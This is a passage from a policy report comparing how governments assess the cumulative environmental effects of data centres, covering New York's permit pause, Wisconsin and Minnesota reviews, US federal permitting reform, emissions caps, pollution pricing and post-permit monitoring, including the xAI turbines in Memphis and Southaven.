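While the study was under way, the federal environment minister approved a port expansion at Abbot Point, and the marine park authority allowed the port to dump up to 3 million cubic metres of dredged mud in the park. After a public outcry, the port's backers dropped the dumping plan.

As a result, in 2015 the two governments published a plan for the reef up to 2050, banned the dumping of mud from new port dredging throughout the World Heritage area, and confined major port expansion to four existing ports. An assessor looking only at Abbot Point could not have produced the limit on port expansion, which required comparing ports along the whole coast. The rules may have cost little, though, because coal prices had fallen and companies were already shelving port plans.

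The reef kept declining. Heat caused mass coral bleaching in 2016, 2017 and several years since, and in 2019 the marine park authority downgraded the reef's outlook from poor to very poor. The assessment had identified climate change as a serious threat, but port rules could not reduce it. A regional study of data centres would have a similar limitation, because it could help a government protect an aquifer it controls but could do much less about greenhouse gases.

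Melbourne's experience is more relevant to the promise of shorter reviews. In 2010, after a strategic assessment of the city's growth, the federal government let builders in the new suburbs proceed without separate federal approvals. In return, the state of Victoria promised to create a 15,000-hectare grassland reserve by 2020. In 2020, ten years after builders received their benefit, the state's auditor-general found that Victoria had acquired only about a tenth of the land. The state was paying for the reserve with fees from developers, which arrived gradually while land prices rose.

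Tiering can save a lot of time. In 2012 the US Bureau of Land Management finished a study of solar power in six south-western states and chose 17 zones for solar plants. In 2015 it approved three plants in the Dry Lake zone near Las Vegas after reviews of less than ten months, which it said was under half the usual time. Three plants in one zone are a small sample. The bureau had also picked the zone partly because it expected few conflicts there, although choosing such places is much of the purpose of a regional study.

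### New York: a pause and a statewide study

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered New York's environmental agency to stop work on discretionary permits for data centres able to draw 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a generic environmental impact statement on the industry. Hochul has said this will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The state already has more than 130 data centres. In May 2026 its grid operator had requests for nearly 12 gigawatts of new data-centre load, more than 8 of which had joined the queue in 2025.

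The study will cover energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), agencies will use it to evaluate the effects of data centres, and the pause bars reviews of individual applications in the meantime. Of the four places compared here, only New York has chosen to study the whole industry before deciding on large projects.

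The pause has large gaps, however. It doesn't apply to local permits, so a data centre that needs no discretionary approval from the state agency can go ahead. So can any project whose application was complete by July 14. The pause also exempts facilities below 50 megawatts. CNHI, a newspaper group, quotes an official who says developers are proposing several facilities below that limit and who wants the state to regulate those above 5 megawatts. The order would not stop twenty 49-megawatt facilities, which together would draw 980 megawatts.

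The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June that includes a one-year moratorium on permits for data centres with a peak load above 20 megawatts, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) adds that the bill would require a public hearing on each project and impose renewable-energy and labour obligations on data centres of 5 megawatts or more. It would exempt projects already under construction. On December 2 the bill was on its way to the governor, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

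A lower size limit would cover more projects, but developers could still build just under it. The state would do better to count small facilities in its scenarios, whether or not it pauses them. This may be difficult because figures for individual sites are often secret or inconsistent. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told Randolph that data and transparency are the hardest part.

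### Wisconsin: a statewide study without a pause

Vantage Data Centers is developing a $15 billion campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, with Oracle and OpenAI. The campus will cover 672 acres and need 1.3 gigawatts in its first phase, according to the Wisconsin Examiner. The state Department of Natural Resources' page, *Port Washington Data Center Proposal*, lists 45 diesel backup generators with a combined output of 87 megawatts. The department issued permits after a limited environmental analysis, without preparing a full environmental impact statement. Crews had been working around the clock for seven months when the Sierra Club sued in July 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

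The parties settled in October. The department had offered the challengers either a full statement on the Port Washington campus or a study of data centres across the state, according to their lawyer in The Daily News' *Wisconsin DNR to study data centers’ environmental costs* (2026). They chose the statewide study, which will examine the direct, indirect and cumulative effects of the expected build-out, including the power plants and lines that serve it. The department has until January 2028 to complete the study, and Vantage must pay the whole cost, according to *Legal Settlement Secured by MEA and Sierra Club Leads to Statewide Environmental*, a press release from Midwest Environmental Advocates, the group that brought the case.

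The choice was reasonable, because a statement on a half-built campus could have changed little. But the settlement does not pause permits, and none of its reported terms makes a permit depend on the findings. The same press release cites a projection by the state's utility regulator that three data-centre projects, including Port Washington, will raise Wisconsin's energy demand by 40% within six years. New or upgraded gas plants would meet most of the increase. By January 2028, utilities may have committed to many of those plants.

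The department must still comply with the state's environmental policy act for each project, and the Sierra Club expects full environmental impact statements on individual proposals where warranted. Those statements would be the best way to use the findings before 2028. The department could publish its estimates of water and power demand as it finishes them and require each new applicant to use them.

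### Minnesota: area-wide reviews that left out the data centre

Minnesota has allowed a form of tiering for decades. In an alternative urban areawide review, a city describes one or more ways an area might develop, studies the effects and adopts a plan to reduce them. Later projects that fit the review's assumptions need no further review. This suits a business park whose tenants are not yet known.

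The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy has sued five cities for using the method on sites where, it says, they knew or suspected that a very large data centre was coming. The table gives only the Center's side of these cases, as of May 2026, and draws on its *Legal updates on MCEA's data center cases* (Anderson, 2026).

| City | What the review described | What companies were planning | Position |
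|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeville | 1.3 million square feet of "light industrial" building | A data centre, since inactive | Judge dismissed the case |
| North Mankato | Development, with no mention of data centres | Two companies considered a data centre, but neither went ahead | The center withdrew its case |
| Hermantown | 1.8 million square feet of "light industrial" building | A Google data centre of at least 700 megawatts | Case on hold while the city updates its review |
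| Pine Island | Up to 3 million square feet of "light industrial" or "technology center" building | A Google data centre of up to 2,700 megawatts | Judge halted all work until the case ends |
| Monticello | A 3-million-square-foot data centre or 5 million square feet of light industry | A data centre, with no figure for its energy use | Case at an early stage |

Floor area is a poor guide to a data centre's effects. At Pine Island, 2,700 megawatts over 3 million square feet comes to 900 watts per square foot, while an ordinary US commercial building averages roughly 1.5. A city that assesses the correct floor area but classifies it as ordinary commercial space can therefore underestimate electricity demand by a factor of several hundred.

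Even when a review gave a figure, the city did not always assess the effects. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy reports that the Pine Island documents put water use at up to 55.7 million gallons (211 million litres) a year, enough to raise the city's consumption by half. Yet the review did not study how this would affect groundwater or nearby private wells. The judge who halted the work on May 22 found that the center was likely to win its case, but has not yet ruled on whether the review was adequate.

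The cities have a partial defence. No data centre went ahead in Lakeville or North Mankato, so a detailed study of one would have been wasted. Cities also cannot describe a building that nobody has designed. But they could have included a data centre as one scenario and assumed the most power and water it might use, as English planners do with the Rochdale envelope. And in Hermantown, the city had known for more than a year that the proposal was for a data centre, according to the center.

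Vague reviews can also hurt the developers who ask for them. The Lakeville judge noted that the city's effort to avoid studying a data centre "very well may limit the future applicability" of its review. A company that later built one there might have no valid review to rely on.

### Alberta: exemptions without a regional plan

Alberta has exempted some of the largest proposals from environmental assessment. One of them, Wonder Valley, would have a capacity of 7.5 gigawatts, about 60% of the record peak demand on the province's grid. If gas plants ran at 60% of that capacity on average, they would emit roughly 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 6% of Alberta's present emissions. Its backers plan to build in phases and may never reach the full size, but a Rochdale envelope could allow for this by assessing the project at its maximum size.

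Alberta could already study such campuses together under the Alberta Land Stewardship Act of 2009, which provides for regional plans that manage cumulative effects. The province has seven planning regions and completed plans for two of them, in 2012 and 2014, but it has not completed one for the Upper Peace region, where Wonder Valley would be built. The plan for the oil sands region set limits for nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide in the air, and a district full of gas turbines would need limits of this kind. The plan's biodiversity framework was due in 2013, but the final version had still not appeared ten years later.

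Developers in the province still need permits, and its grid operator adds up the demand for electricity, but no comparable body adds up the exhaust, water use and cleared land.

| Place | What officials study | Timing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | The industry across the state | Before state permits for 50 megawatts or more | Local permits and smaller sites |
| Wisconsin | The expected build-out and its power supply | By January 2028, while permits continue | No permit has to wait for the findings |
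| Minnesota cities | One area of one city | Before permits | Several reviews did not describe the data centre |
| Alberta | Each permit's own subject, with no general assessment of some very large campuses | During permitting | The combined effects of several campuses |

### What makes an area-wide review useful

A useful review needs both legal force and substantial information about data centres. The Minnesota reviews had legal force, since projects that fitted them could skip further study, but they contained little information about data centres. Wisconsin's study should provide much more, though it has no legal force so far.

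The review should state the largest load the area might receive, in megawatts, litres of water and hours of engine running, but it doesn't need to name the company. A city that has signed a confidentiality agreement could keep Google's name secret and still tell residents that it expects a load of 2,700 megawatts. If the agreement forbids even that, the city should not use the review to excuse the project from further study.

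The review should also produce conditions that an official can use to judge the next application. A limit of 67 million litres for each data centre would do more for the aquifer than an instruction to "minimise water use", which every applicant could claim to have followed. A permitting officer could check compliance with the limit in an afternoon, and a neighbour could challenge a mistake.

Melbourne shows why developers should not benefit from a plan before its protections are in place. Officials could approve capacity in stages. If the plan depends on a new water-recycling plant, they could permit three data centres now and three more only once the plant is working. This would be awkward for companies that want certainty about the later sites, but it would give them a reason to help finish the plant.

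Officials must also know when the review is out of date. Minnesota normally requires an update after five years if development is still going on, but five years is a long time in this industry. Officials could instead reopen the review when approved projects have taken, say, 80% of the available water, or when developers switch to a kind of cooling or power supply that it did not consider.

### Fast growth and uncertain scenarios

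Data centres can multiply faster than officials can study them. More than two-thirds of New York's queue in May 2026 had arrived during 2025, so a study that fixed its list of projects at the end of 2024 would have missed most of that queue. If electricity use by Wisconsin's AI data centres grew at the 2025 worldwide rate of 50% a year, it would rise by about two-thirds in the 15 months between the settlement and the deadline.

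This is a serious problem for a study meant to list every project. It matters less for one that estimates how much an aquifer or an air basin can take, because that capacity changes slowly. With faster growth, developers just use it up sooner. Officials could publish a provisional limit within a few months from existing records and revise it as the research comes in.

Another objection is that scenarios are guesses. That is true, and officials who planned everything around one scenario could go badly wrong. In the aquifer example, the same condition works under slow and fast growth, so officials don't need to know which will happen. Other decisions do depend on the guess. A new power line, for example, might be essential if fifteen data centres come but a waste of money if only two do. Officials could secure the route now and build the line only once developers have signed contracts and paid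 deposits.

### The cost of a pause, and local moratoria

New York's pause halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). If the projects resume after a year, the state loses a year of their taxes and wages rather than the full $10 billion. It loses the whole benefit of any project that leaves. Companies are more likely to leave if the pause is open-ended, because a known end date is easier to plan around. A fixed deadline, with interim conditions if the study is late, would prevent much of this loss.

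A pause may also raise emissions. In 2022, electricity generation in upstate New York emitted an average of about 125 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, compared with around 400 in the grid region that includes Ohio and West Virginia, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. At those average rates, global emissions would rise if more than about 31% of the paused capacity moved to that region. If gas plants met the extra demand in both places, the pause would probably not raise emissions. New York's study could determine which case is closer to the truth, and should do so before the state makes the pause permanent.

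Towns and counties can do less than states, since a developer can build in the next county. Some have paused building anyway, including a Maryland county that adopted a two-year moratorium in July 2026. Casper (2026), in *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*, counted similar state proposals in at least a dozen states beyond New York and Maine. Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month moratorium in April. Beveridge & Diamond also list a Texas moratorium of August 3, pending a state audit, among the measures other states are considering or drafting.

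A local moratorium can still be worthwhile if officials use the time to write rules. Monticello passed an ordinance on data centres in April 2026, and the developer there must now satisfy it before receiving any permits. A county that had already measured its water, air and spare grid capacity could defend an emergency moratorium with better evidence than Imperial County had, and might not need one.

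## Speed, limits and prices: the case against more assessment

A county needs time to measure its air and water before it permits anything, but a broad coalition in the United States thinks public bodies already take too long. The coalition includes trade unions, renewable-energy companies, oil producers and the White House. On December 3, 2026, it won a federal law to speed up permits. Its arguments concern the environment as well as money and national security.

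### The case for building faster

Delaying a clean project harms the environment. Suppose a new power line would connect 1,000 megawatts of wind turbines that run at 40% of capacity. Each year they would generate 3.5 terawatt-hours and, if they replaced gas, avoid about 1.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A review that delayed the line by four years would therefore add about 5.6 million tonnes of emissions. The review might find a better route for the line, but the benefit would have to be large to outweigh those emissions.

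Real transmission lines have taken much longer. SunZia, which carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years to go from proposal to the start of construction in 2023. Environmental review was only part of the reason. The military also objected to a route near a missile range.

Supporters of faster permitting also point out that a study does not reduce pollution by itself, since the agency may still approve the project. The money for a thousand-page analysis might do more good if spent on catalysts for the gas engines.

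A developer waiting for a permit pays interest on land and equipment it cannot use, and investors may go elsewhere if they cannot predict when the wait will end. Jared Golden, a Democrat who co-sponsored the House's main permitting bill, complained of a process "ripe for litigation abuses", according to ENR's *Federal Permitting*. China adds power stations far faster than the United States does, and supporters of faster permitting also fear, on security grounds, that the most capable AI systems will end up wherever electricity is easiest to get.

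That fear is hard to test, but delays can accumulate as pollution does. A one-year delay that hardly matters to the country when it affects one campus could matter a great deal if it affected every campus.

### How long reviews and lawsuits take

The most cited recent figures come from a White House economic analysis, which Waters (2026) summarises in *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*. As of 2022, federal agencies took about 4.2 years on average to prepare a full environmental impact statement. Unsuccessful lawsuits delayed projects by a median of 18 months, and successful ones added about two and a half years. Waters warns against adding these figures together, because the first measures preparation time and the others cover only projects challenged in court.

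The average time for environmental impact statements is somewhat out of date. Congress set a two-year deadline for them in 2023, and the median statement took a little over two years in the White House council's count for 2024.

Lawsuits are rare overall but common for large projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) reports that more than 100,000 federal actions a year are subject to the Act, and that fewer than 1% of them get a full environmental impact statement. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University looked only at large energy and transport projects with full statements. They found that opponents had sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar plants, half of the pipelines and about a third of the power lines. The number of solar plants was small, but the pattern supports the complaint that litigation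 delays clean energy.

Agencies usually win these cases. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster building, examined 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies had won about 80%. The House Natural Resources Committee (2025) cited the institute's work in a memo for a hearing on the Act. Failed lawsuits are the reformers' best evidence, since they delay a project by 18 months even though the judges find nothing unlawful. The time lost to successful lawsuits is harder to call waste, because in those cases the agency had broken the law. The estimates of both delays may also exaggerate the effect of going to court, since projects that attract lawsuits tend to have other troubles, such as weak financing or a hostile state government.

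Very little of this evidence concerns data centres. Most data centres stand on private land and need no federal approval, so the statistics describe highways, mines, pipelines and forest plans. The disputes in Faribault, Imperial County, Pine Island and Port Washington all arose under state law, so a faster federal process would not have shortened them. Federal delay affects data centres mainly through the power lines and pipelines that serve them. The case for faster federal review is therefore strong for a power line that crosses federal land, but much weaker for a data hall in a Minnesota suburb.

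### Executive Order 14318 and categorical exclusions

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, on federal permits for data centres, in July 2025. It covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the lines, gas turbines, substations and other equipment that supply them. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The order told agencies to offer such projects financial support, find federal land for them, and identify polluted industrial sites for reuse. It also told agencies to presume that federal funding does not by itself make a federal review necessary if it covers less than half of a project's cost.

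The order also directed the White House council to work with agencies on new categorical exclusions for these projects. A categorical exclusion is a class of actions that an agency declares in advance to have no significant effect, such as repaving a car park. Officials then approve each case without an assessment unless they find extraordinary circumstances, such as an endangered species on the site.

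Excluding whole classes of action from detailed review saves a great deal of pointless work, but it suits data centres badly. Under the 1978 rules, an agency could exclude a class of actions only if they had no significant effect "individually or cumulatively". Congress dropped the cumulative condition in 2023, and an agency can now exclude a class of actions if they "normally" have no significant effect. One data centre with closed-loop cooling might pass that test even though fifteen of them on one grid might have a significant effect together. Officials applying the exclusion to each in turn would never have to consider the combined effect.

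An agency could limit the exclusion and still keep most of the time it saves. For example, the exclusion could cover data centres on old industrial land until their combined demand in a county reaches 500 megawatts. After that, the next one would need an assessment.

### From the SPEED Act to the law of December 2026

The House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196 on December 18, 2025, with support from 11 Democrats, according to *House Approves Comprehensive NEPA Reform Package* (2025), a bulletin from CSAC, California's association of counties. The Supreme Court's 2025 railway ruling lets agencies leave out the effects of separate projects. The version of the bill that a House committee approved, reproduced by the tracking site Bill Sponsor, went further by forbidding them to consider effects relating to "separate existing or potential future projects". Under that version, an agency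 could not legally count three data centres already on an aquifer before approving a fourth. Representative Diana DeGette said in the House debate that the bill "blindfolds the agencies", according to the Congressional Record.

The SPEED Act did not become law. On September 30, 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a different bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, according to *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands* (Groetzinger, 2026), a statement from a conservation group that opposed the bill. The White House announced the signing two days later in *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

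BAAJA's wording on the effects that agencies must study is milder than the SPEED Act's. Section 1101 of *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (Capito, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which the sponsors put forward in November, requires agencies to consider the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" of major federal actions "on the human environment of the United States". The table shows how each wording applies to the fourth data centre.

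| Text | Effects to be studied | May the agency count the first three data centres? |
|---|---|---|
| The 1969 Act as amended in 2023 | Reasonably foreseeable effects | Yes, but courts will seldom insist |
| SPEED Act, committee version | Only effects that the immediate project proximately causes | No |
| BAAJA, section 1101 of the November substitute | Reasonably foreseeable effects on the United States | Yes, but courts will seldom insist |

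Waters, by contrast, says BAAJA limits agencies to effects with a close causal link to the immediate project and excludes the effects of separate projects. Section 1101 contains no such limit, and the description matches the SPEED Act almost phrase for phrase, so Waters may have confused the two bills.

The words "of the United States" could matter near a border. If a federal agency had to review a data centre in Imperial County, it could read that phrase as permission to exclude air quality in Mexicali, Mexico.

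Other parts of BAAJA do more to weaken review. *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, an analysis by More Than Just Parks, an advocacy group that opposed the bill, reports that the bill lists 15 kinds of action that never count as major federal actions, including some gas pipeline work. Agencies must also drop any alternative that does not meet the project sponsor's goals. A data-centre company that defined its goal as 500 megawatts at one site could rule out the study of a smaller campus.

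Agencies also do not have to consider research published after they announce a review, according to *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Bookbinder, 2026), a memo by an environmental lawyer who opposed the bill. If a state published a new study of an aquifer six months into a two-year review, the agency could ignore it. Reviews need a cut-off date because new papers keep appearing, but a date near the end of the public comment period would serve the same purpose and exclude less research.

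The original bill let agencies combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover one action, but they could not combine overlapping exclusions that depend on size, acreage or cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). This exception works against project splitting, because without it a developer could have combined several small exclusions to cover a large site.

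The change to lawsuits is probably the most important. Challengers now have 150 days to sue instead of six years. Bookbinder (2026) concedes in an earlier memo, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, that 150 days is enough for anyone who followed the review. His main objection is that when challengers win, a court may only send the study back to the agency, and the project's approval remains in effect while the agency corrects the study. Under that rule, the Forest Service could have built the Idaho logging road while it was still working on the study of the timber sales.

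Bookbinder says this effectively repeals the 1969 Act. The law firm Arnold & Porter disagrees in a memorandum published by C2ES Action (2026), a clean-energy group that supported the bill and paid for the analysis. The firm argues that courts keep most of their usual powers under other statutes, such as those on water and public land, and that agencies will still want a sound study to defend permits issued under those statutes. This is persuasive where another statute protects the thing at risk, but it offers little reassurance about harms that no other federal statute limits, such as noise or the combined demand on a grid. In *What's Left of NEPA?*, the law professor Farber (2026) adds that the Act had already lost much of its force in the three years before the bill.

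In return, the country should get more power lines. *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that BAAJA expands federal authority over interstate lines and includes provisions to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. C2ES Action expects lower electricity prices and emissions. The climate benefit is modest. Bookbinder cites a study by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, whose middle case shows a 3% cut in power-sector emissions in 2040. At today's level of emissions, that would be nearly 50 million tonnes a year, about as much as on-site gas plants for data centres may emit by 2030.

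### Permits that are hard to reopen

BAAJA also makes federal permits much harder to revoke or change once a private project has all the permits it needs. Renewable-energy companies wanted this because the Trump administration had obstructed approved wind farms. But cumulative harm often becomes visible only after many projects have been approved, and officials may then need to revisit the earlier permits.

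Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group, notes that an agency may change a permit to prevent harm to health or the environment only if the harm is "immediate", which would exclude a slow rise in cancer risk. Arnold & Porter answers that another exception covers action under any applicable law or regulation, including rules that apply to everyone. No court has yet ruled on this. If the firm is right, a government can still impose a general limit on all the data centres in an area, though reopening their permits one by one may be difficult and expensive. This makes it more important to set the limit early when permits are fast and secure.

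### A cap after too many permits

British Columbia set the limit late. The Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous community in the north-east of the province, have treaty rights to hunt, fish and trap. Over several decades the province approved gas wells, pipelines, roads and logging across their territory. By 2018, about 85% of it lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance.

In *Yahey v British Columbia* (2021), Justice Emily Burke of the province's Supreme Court held that the province had breached the treaty through the accumulation of permits. The community did not have to show that any one well had breached it. She found that the province had no adequate way to check the total effect on treaty rights before issuing another permit. She gave the two sides six months to negotiate, after which the province could not authorise any more activities that added to the breach.

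The province did not appeal. In January 2023 it agreed with the community to limit new disturbance from oil and gas to 750 hectares a year while they planned the area's future together. It also promised money to restore damaged land. If a well pad and its road take 5 hectares, the limit allows 150 a year. The 151st has to wait, use land that is already cleared, or take the place of another, and an official no longer has to decide whether it would be significant by itself.

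A yearly limit slows the damage without ending it. Clearing at the maximum for ten years would disturb another 7,500 hectares, so the total disturbed area falls only if people restore land faster than companies clear it. The agreement also came after most of the harm was done, and by then companies in the area had spent a year and a half unsure which permits they could get. An earlier cap would have been better for both sides.

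Treaty 8, the treaty at issue in the Yahey case, also covers northern Alberta, including the proposed Wonder Valley site. The judgment does not bind Alberta's courts, but the province risks the same kind of claim if it approves several gas-powered campuses on Treaty 8 land without assessing their combined effects.

### A plantwide limit

US air law allows an emissions cap for a single site. Normally, the operator of a large pollution source needs a demanding permit for any change that would significantly raise its emissions, which for nitrogen oxides usually means by at least 40 tons a year. Since 2002, operators have been able to choose a plantwide limit instead, which regulators set at the plant's recent actual emissions plus that threshold. For ten years, the operator can then replace or add equipment without the demanding permit, as long as the plant's total emissions stay within the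 limit.

Suppose the gas engines on an AI campus emit 300 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The owner adds engines in the first, fifth and ninth years, and each addition emits another 35 tons a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency presumes that changes three or more years apart are unrelated, so without a plantwide limit it would probably review each addition separately.

| Year | Added (tons a year) | Campus total | Reviewed as a separate change | Under a plantwide limit of 340 tons |
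|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 335 | Below 40, so no major review | Allowed |
| 5 | 35 | 370 | Below 40, so no major review | 30 tons over |
| 9 | 35 | 405 | Below 40, so no major review | 65 tons over |

If each addition is reviewed separately, emissions can rise by 105 tons, more than two and a half times the amount that counts as significant. Under the limit, the second addition would push total emissions over the allowed amount. The owner could then fit catalysts to the older engines, run them less, or apply for a higher limit and go through the full review.

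The owner also benefits, because it can replace an engine without waiting months for the demanding permit, though the state may still require a simpler one. This is valuable in an industry that changes its equipment every few years. In the 1990s regulators tested the idea at a few sites, including an Intel chip factory in Oregon that changed its processes too often for regulators to permit each change in time.

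The limit is based on the plant's existing emissions, so a dirtier plant gets a higher limit. It also covers only one site, so ten campuses in a valley could each stay within a 340-ton limit and together emit 3,400 tons.

A cap on the group's total emissions solves that problem. In 1990 Congress capped sulphur dioxide from US power stations at about 9 million tons a year, roughly half of their 1980 emissions, and let the owners trade allowances to emit it. Anyone opening a new coal plant had to obtain allowances from someone else, so the new plant did not raise the total. Emissions later fell well below the cap. A state could cap nitrogen oxides from a valley's data centres in the same way, although it would need legal authority, and existing companies would fight over their shares of the allowances.

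### A price on the damage

Governments can also charge for harm. The economist Nicholas Muller estimated in 2026 that US data centres had caused about $25 billion in external damage in 2025, meaning harm to people other than the companies and their customers. Without a charge, the companies and customers have no financial reason to avoid this harm.

Analysts making estimates of this kind generally start by working out which power stations served the data centres and how much each emitted. They then model where the pollution went and how many people breathed it. Finally, they put a dollar value on the extra deaths and illness, and on the damage from each tonne of greenhouse gas.

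If US data centres used around 200 terawatt-hours in 2025, Muller's total of $25 billion in damage comes to about $125 per megawatt-hour, which is more than many large industrial customers pay for the electricity itself. If charged at that rate, a campus drawing a steady 500 megawatts would owe nearly $550 million a year. The company might buy cleaner power, move, or decide that its computing was worth the charge. Muller's total leaves out the benefits of data centres, so it does not show that the country would be better off without them.

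A price also applies without a threshold of significance. A project responsible for 1% of the pollution pays for its 1%, and a developer who splits a 360-megawatt campus into four parts gets four bills that add up to the same amount as one bill for the whole campus. This removes most of the incentive to split projects.

The right price is uncertain, however. A megawatt-hour of gas power emits about 400 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which causes $76 in damage at the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of $190 per tonne, but only about $20 at the $51 per tonne the government used two years earlier. Health damage also depends on how many people live downwind, so a single national average would overcharge a remote wind-powered campus and undercharge one beside a city's gas plant.

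The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 when a price on pollution works better than a cap. A price is usually safer if each extra ton does about the same harm as the last, because a badly chosen cap could force companies to spend far more than the harm is worth. This is roughly the case for carbon dioxide from one country's data centres. A cap is safer if harm rises steeply past some point, because a price set slightly too low could let companies cross that point. An example is a river that loses its trout when people take more than 70% of the water.

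### What limits and prices cannot do

Neither tool ensures that a project is built on a good site. The 340-ton limit would be the same whether the engines stood in open desert or next to a school, and a rich company could pay a pollution charge and build beside houses. Trading can make this worse if the plants that buy extra allowances are all in one neighbourhood. Somebody still has to compare locations, which a project assessment can do well.

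Limits and prices also work only on harms that someone has already identified and measured. Muller's total could not include the cost of a hum that nobody had recorded. A regulator who caps nitrogen oxides will not learn from the cap that a campus's wells are drying up a farmer's spring. In the Yahey case, the court relied partly on hunters' and trappers' accounts of where the animals had gone.

Assessment could be shorter where good limits exist. If a valley already had caps on water use and nitrogen oxide emissions, the assessor of a new data centre could check in a day whether it fitted under both. Most of the study could then cover noise, the choice of site and the exhaust at the nearest homes. Without the caps, dropping the wider study would save time but leave the valley's total water use and emissions unknown.

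Residents would also lose their public hearing if a charge or a cap replaced assessment altogether. In Imperial County, people wanted to question the developer about water, noise and the generators beside their homes. A pollution charge would not have given them that chance, and the money would have gone to the government unless the law required otherwise.

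## After the permit: monitoring, audit and enforcement

A cap, a charge or a permit condition works only if somebody measures what a site does once it is running. This stage, called follow-up, is often the weakest part of an assessment. Before approval, a developer will pay for studies because it needs the agency's consent. Afterwards, it has less reason to pay for measurements, which might reveal a breach or help a neighbour's lawsuit. The agency's staff have moved on to the next application, and they can usually demand data only if the permit requires it.

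The law often requires little monitoring after a permit is granted. Because the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 does not oblige US agencies to reduce the harm they describe, they seldom have a duty to check on it later. Since 1989, however, California has required agencies to monitor the mitigation they adopt, and the 2014 amendments to the EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive required member states to provide for monitoring of significant harm.

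Follow-up includes three activities that people often confuse.

| Activity | What it establishes | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | How much the site uses and emits, and how its surroundings change | The operator, sometimes a public agency |
| Compliance inspection | Whether the operator is keeping the permit's conditions | The permitting agency |
| Independent audit | Whether the predictions were right and the data can be trusted | Somebody whom neither the operator nor the permitting office controls |

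Suppose an assessment assumes that a data centre's diesel engines will run for 20 hours a year, the permit allows 500, and they run for 200. Monitoring would record the 200 hours, and an inspector would correctly find no breach. Only an auditor who compared the log with the assessment would notice that the neighbours were exposed to ten times the predicted exhaust.

### How accurate predictions have been

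In a 1987 study, Paul Culhane and colleagues checked 239 forecasts from 29 US environmental impact statements. Few of the forecasts were plainly wrong, but fewer than 30% were clearly close to what happened. The rest were mostly too vague to judge, and less than a quarter gave a number. A forecast that noise will "increase somewhat", for example, is hard to prove wrong.

In a national audit of Australian environmental impact statements, published in 1991, Ralf Buckley tested only numerical predictions, and only for the small minority of projects with usable monitoring data. He scored each prediction by dividing the smaller of the predicted and actual figures by the larger, so a prediction that was out by a factor of two scored 50%. The average score was 44% overall and 33% where the actual impact was more severe than expected. In an earlier British study, Ronald Bisset could likewise check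 only 77 of 791 predictions for four large developments, and judged 57 of those 77 probably accurate.

Newer studies cover narrower subjects. In 2005 Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared traffic forecasts with actual traffic for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Rail lines carried about half the expected passengers on average, and half of the road forecasts were out by more than 20%. Environmental assessments depend on forecasts of use to predict noise and exhaust. In a 2016 study based on searches for dead bats at British wind farms, Paul Lintott and colleagues found that assessments made before construction were a poor guide to how many bats the turbines killed.

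These samples are small, and most of the predictions are decades old. Projects with good records may also be better run than average. Still, a twofold error would take several of this report's invented aquifers and rivers past their limits, so officials should not treat a prediction as settled once they have approved the project. They should also insist on testable predictions, such as a maximum of 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 45 decibels at the nearest bedroom window at night.

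### The xAI turbines

A pollution source that never gets a permit is not subject to most of the monitoring a permit would require. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX, uses gas turbines to power its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. This lack of monitoring is the main issue in the dispute over those turbines.

At the first data centre, more than 30 temporary turbines ran under a 364-day rule, according to the Memphis newspaper Tri-State Defender. The county health department permitted 15 permanent turbines there in July 2025, and the county's air board upheld the permit by six to one in December.

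xAI built the power plant for Colossus 2 less than ten miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that it needed no air permit. Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, reports that the regulator gave two reasons. The turbines were "mobile" because they sat on trailers, and "temporary" because each would run for less than 12 months. The company brought 18 turbines in August 2025, had 46 by the following May and 69 by July 2026. The regulator said that xAI did not have to give notice when it added more.

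The NAACP's April 2026 lawsuit covers 27 turbines that could together emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 63 tons each (*Complaint*, 2026). One turbine would fall well below the 250-ton threshold for a major new source, but four would exceed it, and all 27 could emit nearly seven times the threshold. A major source requires modelling to test whether the whole area's air will still meet national standards, which is the closest US air law comes to a cumulative assessment. Because of the exemption, nobody had to do that modelling for the temporary turbines.

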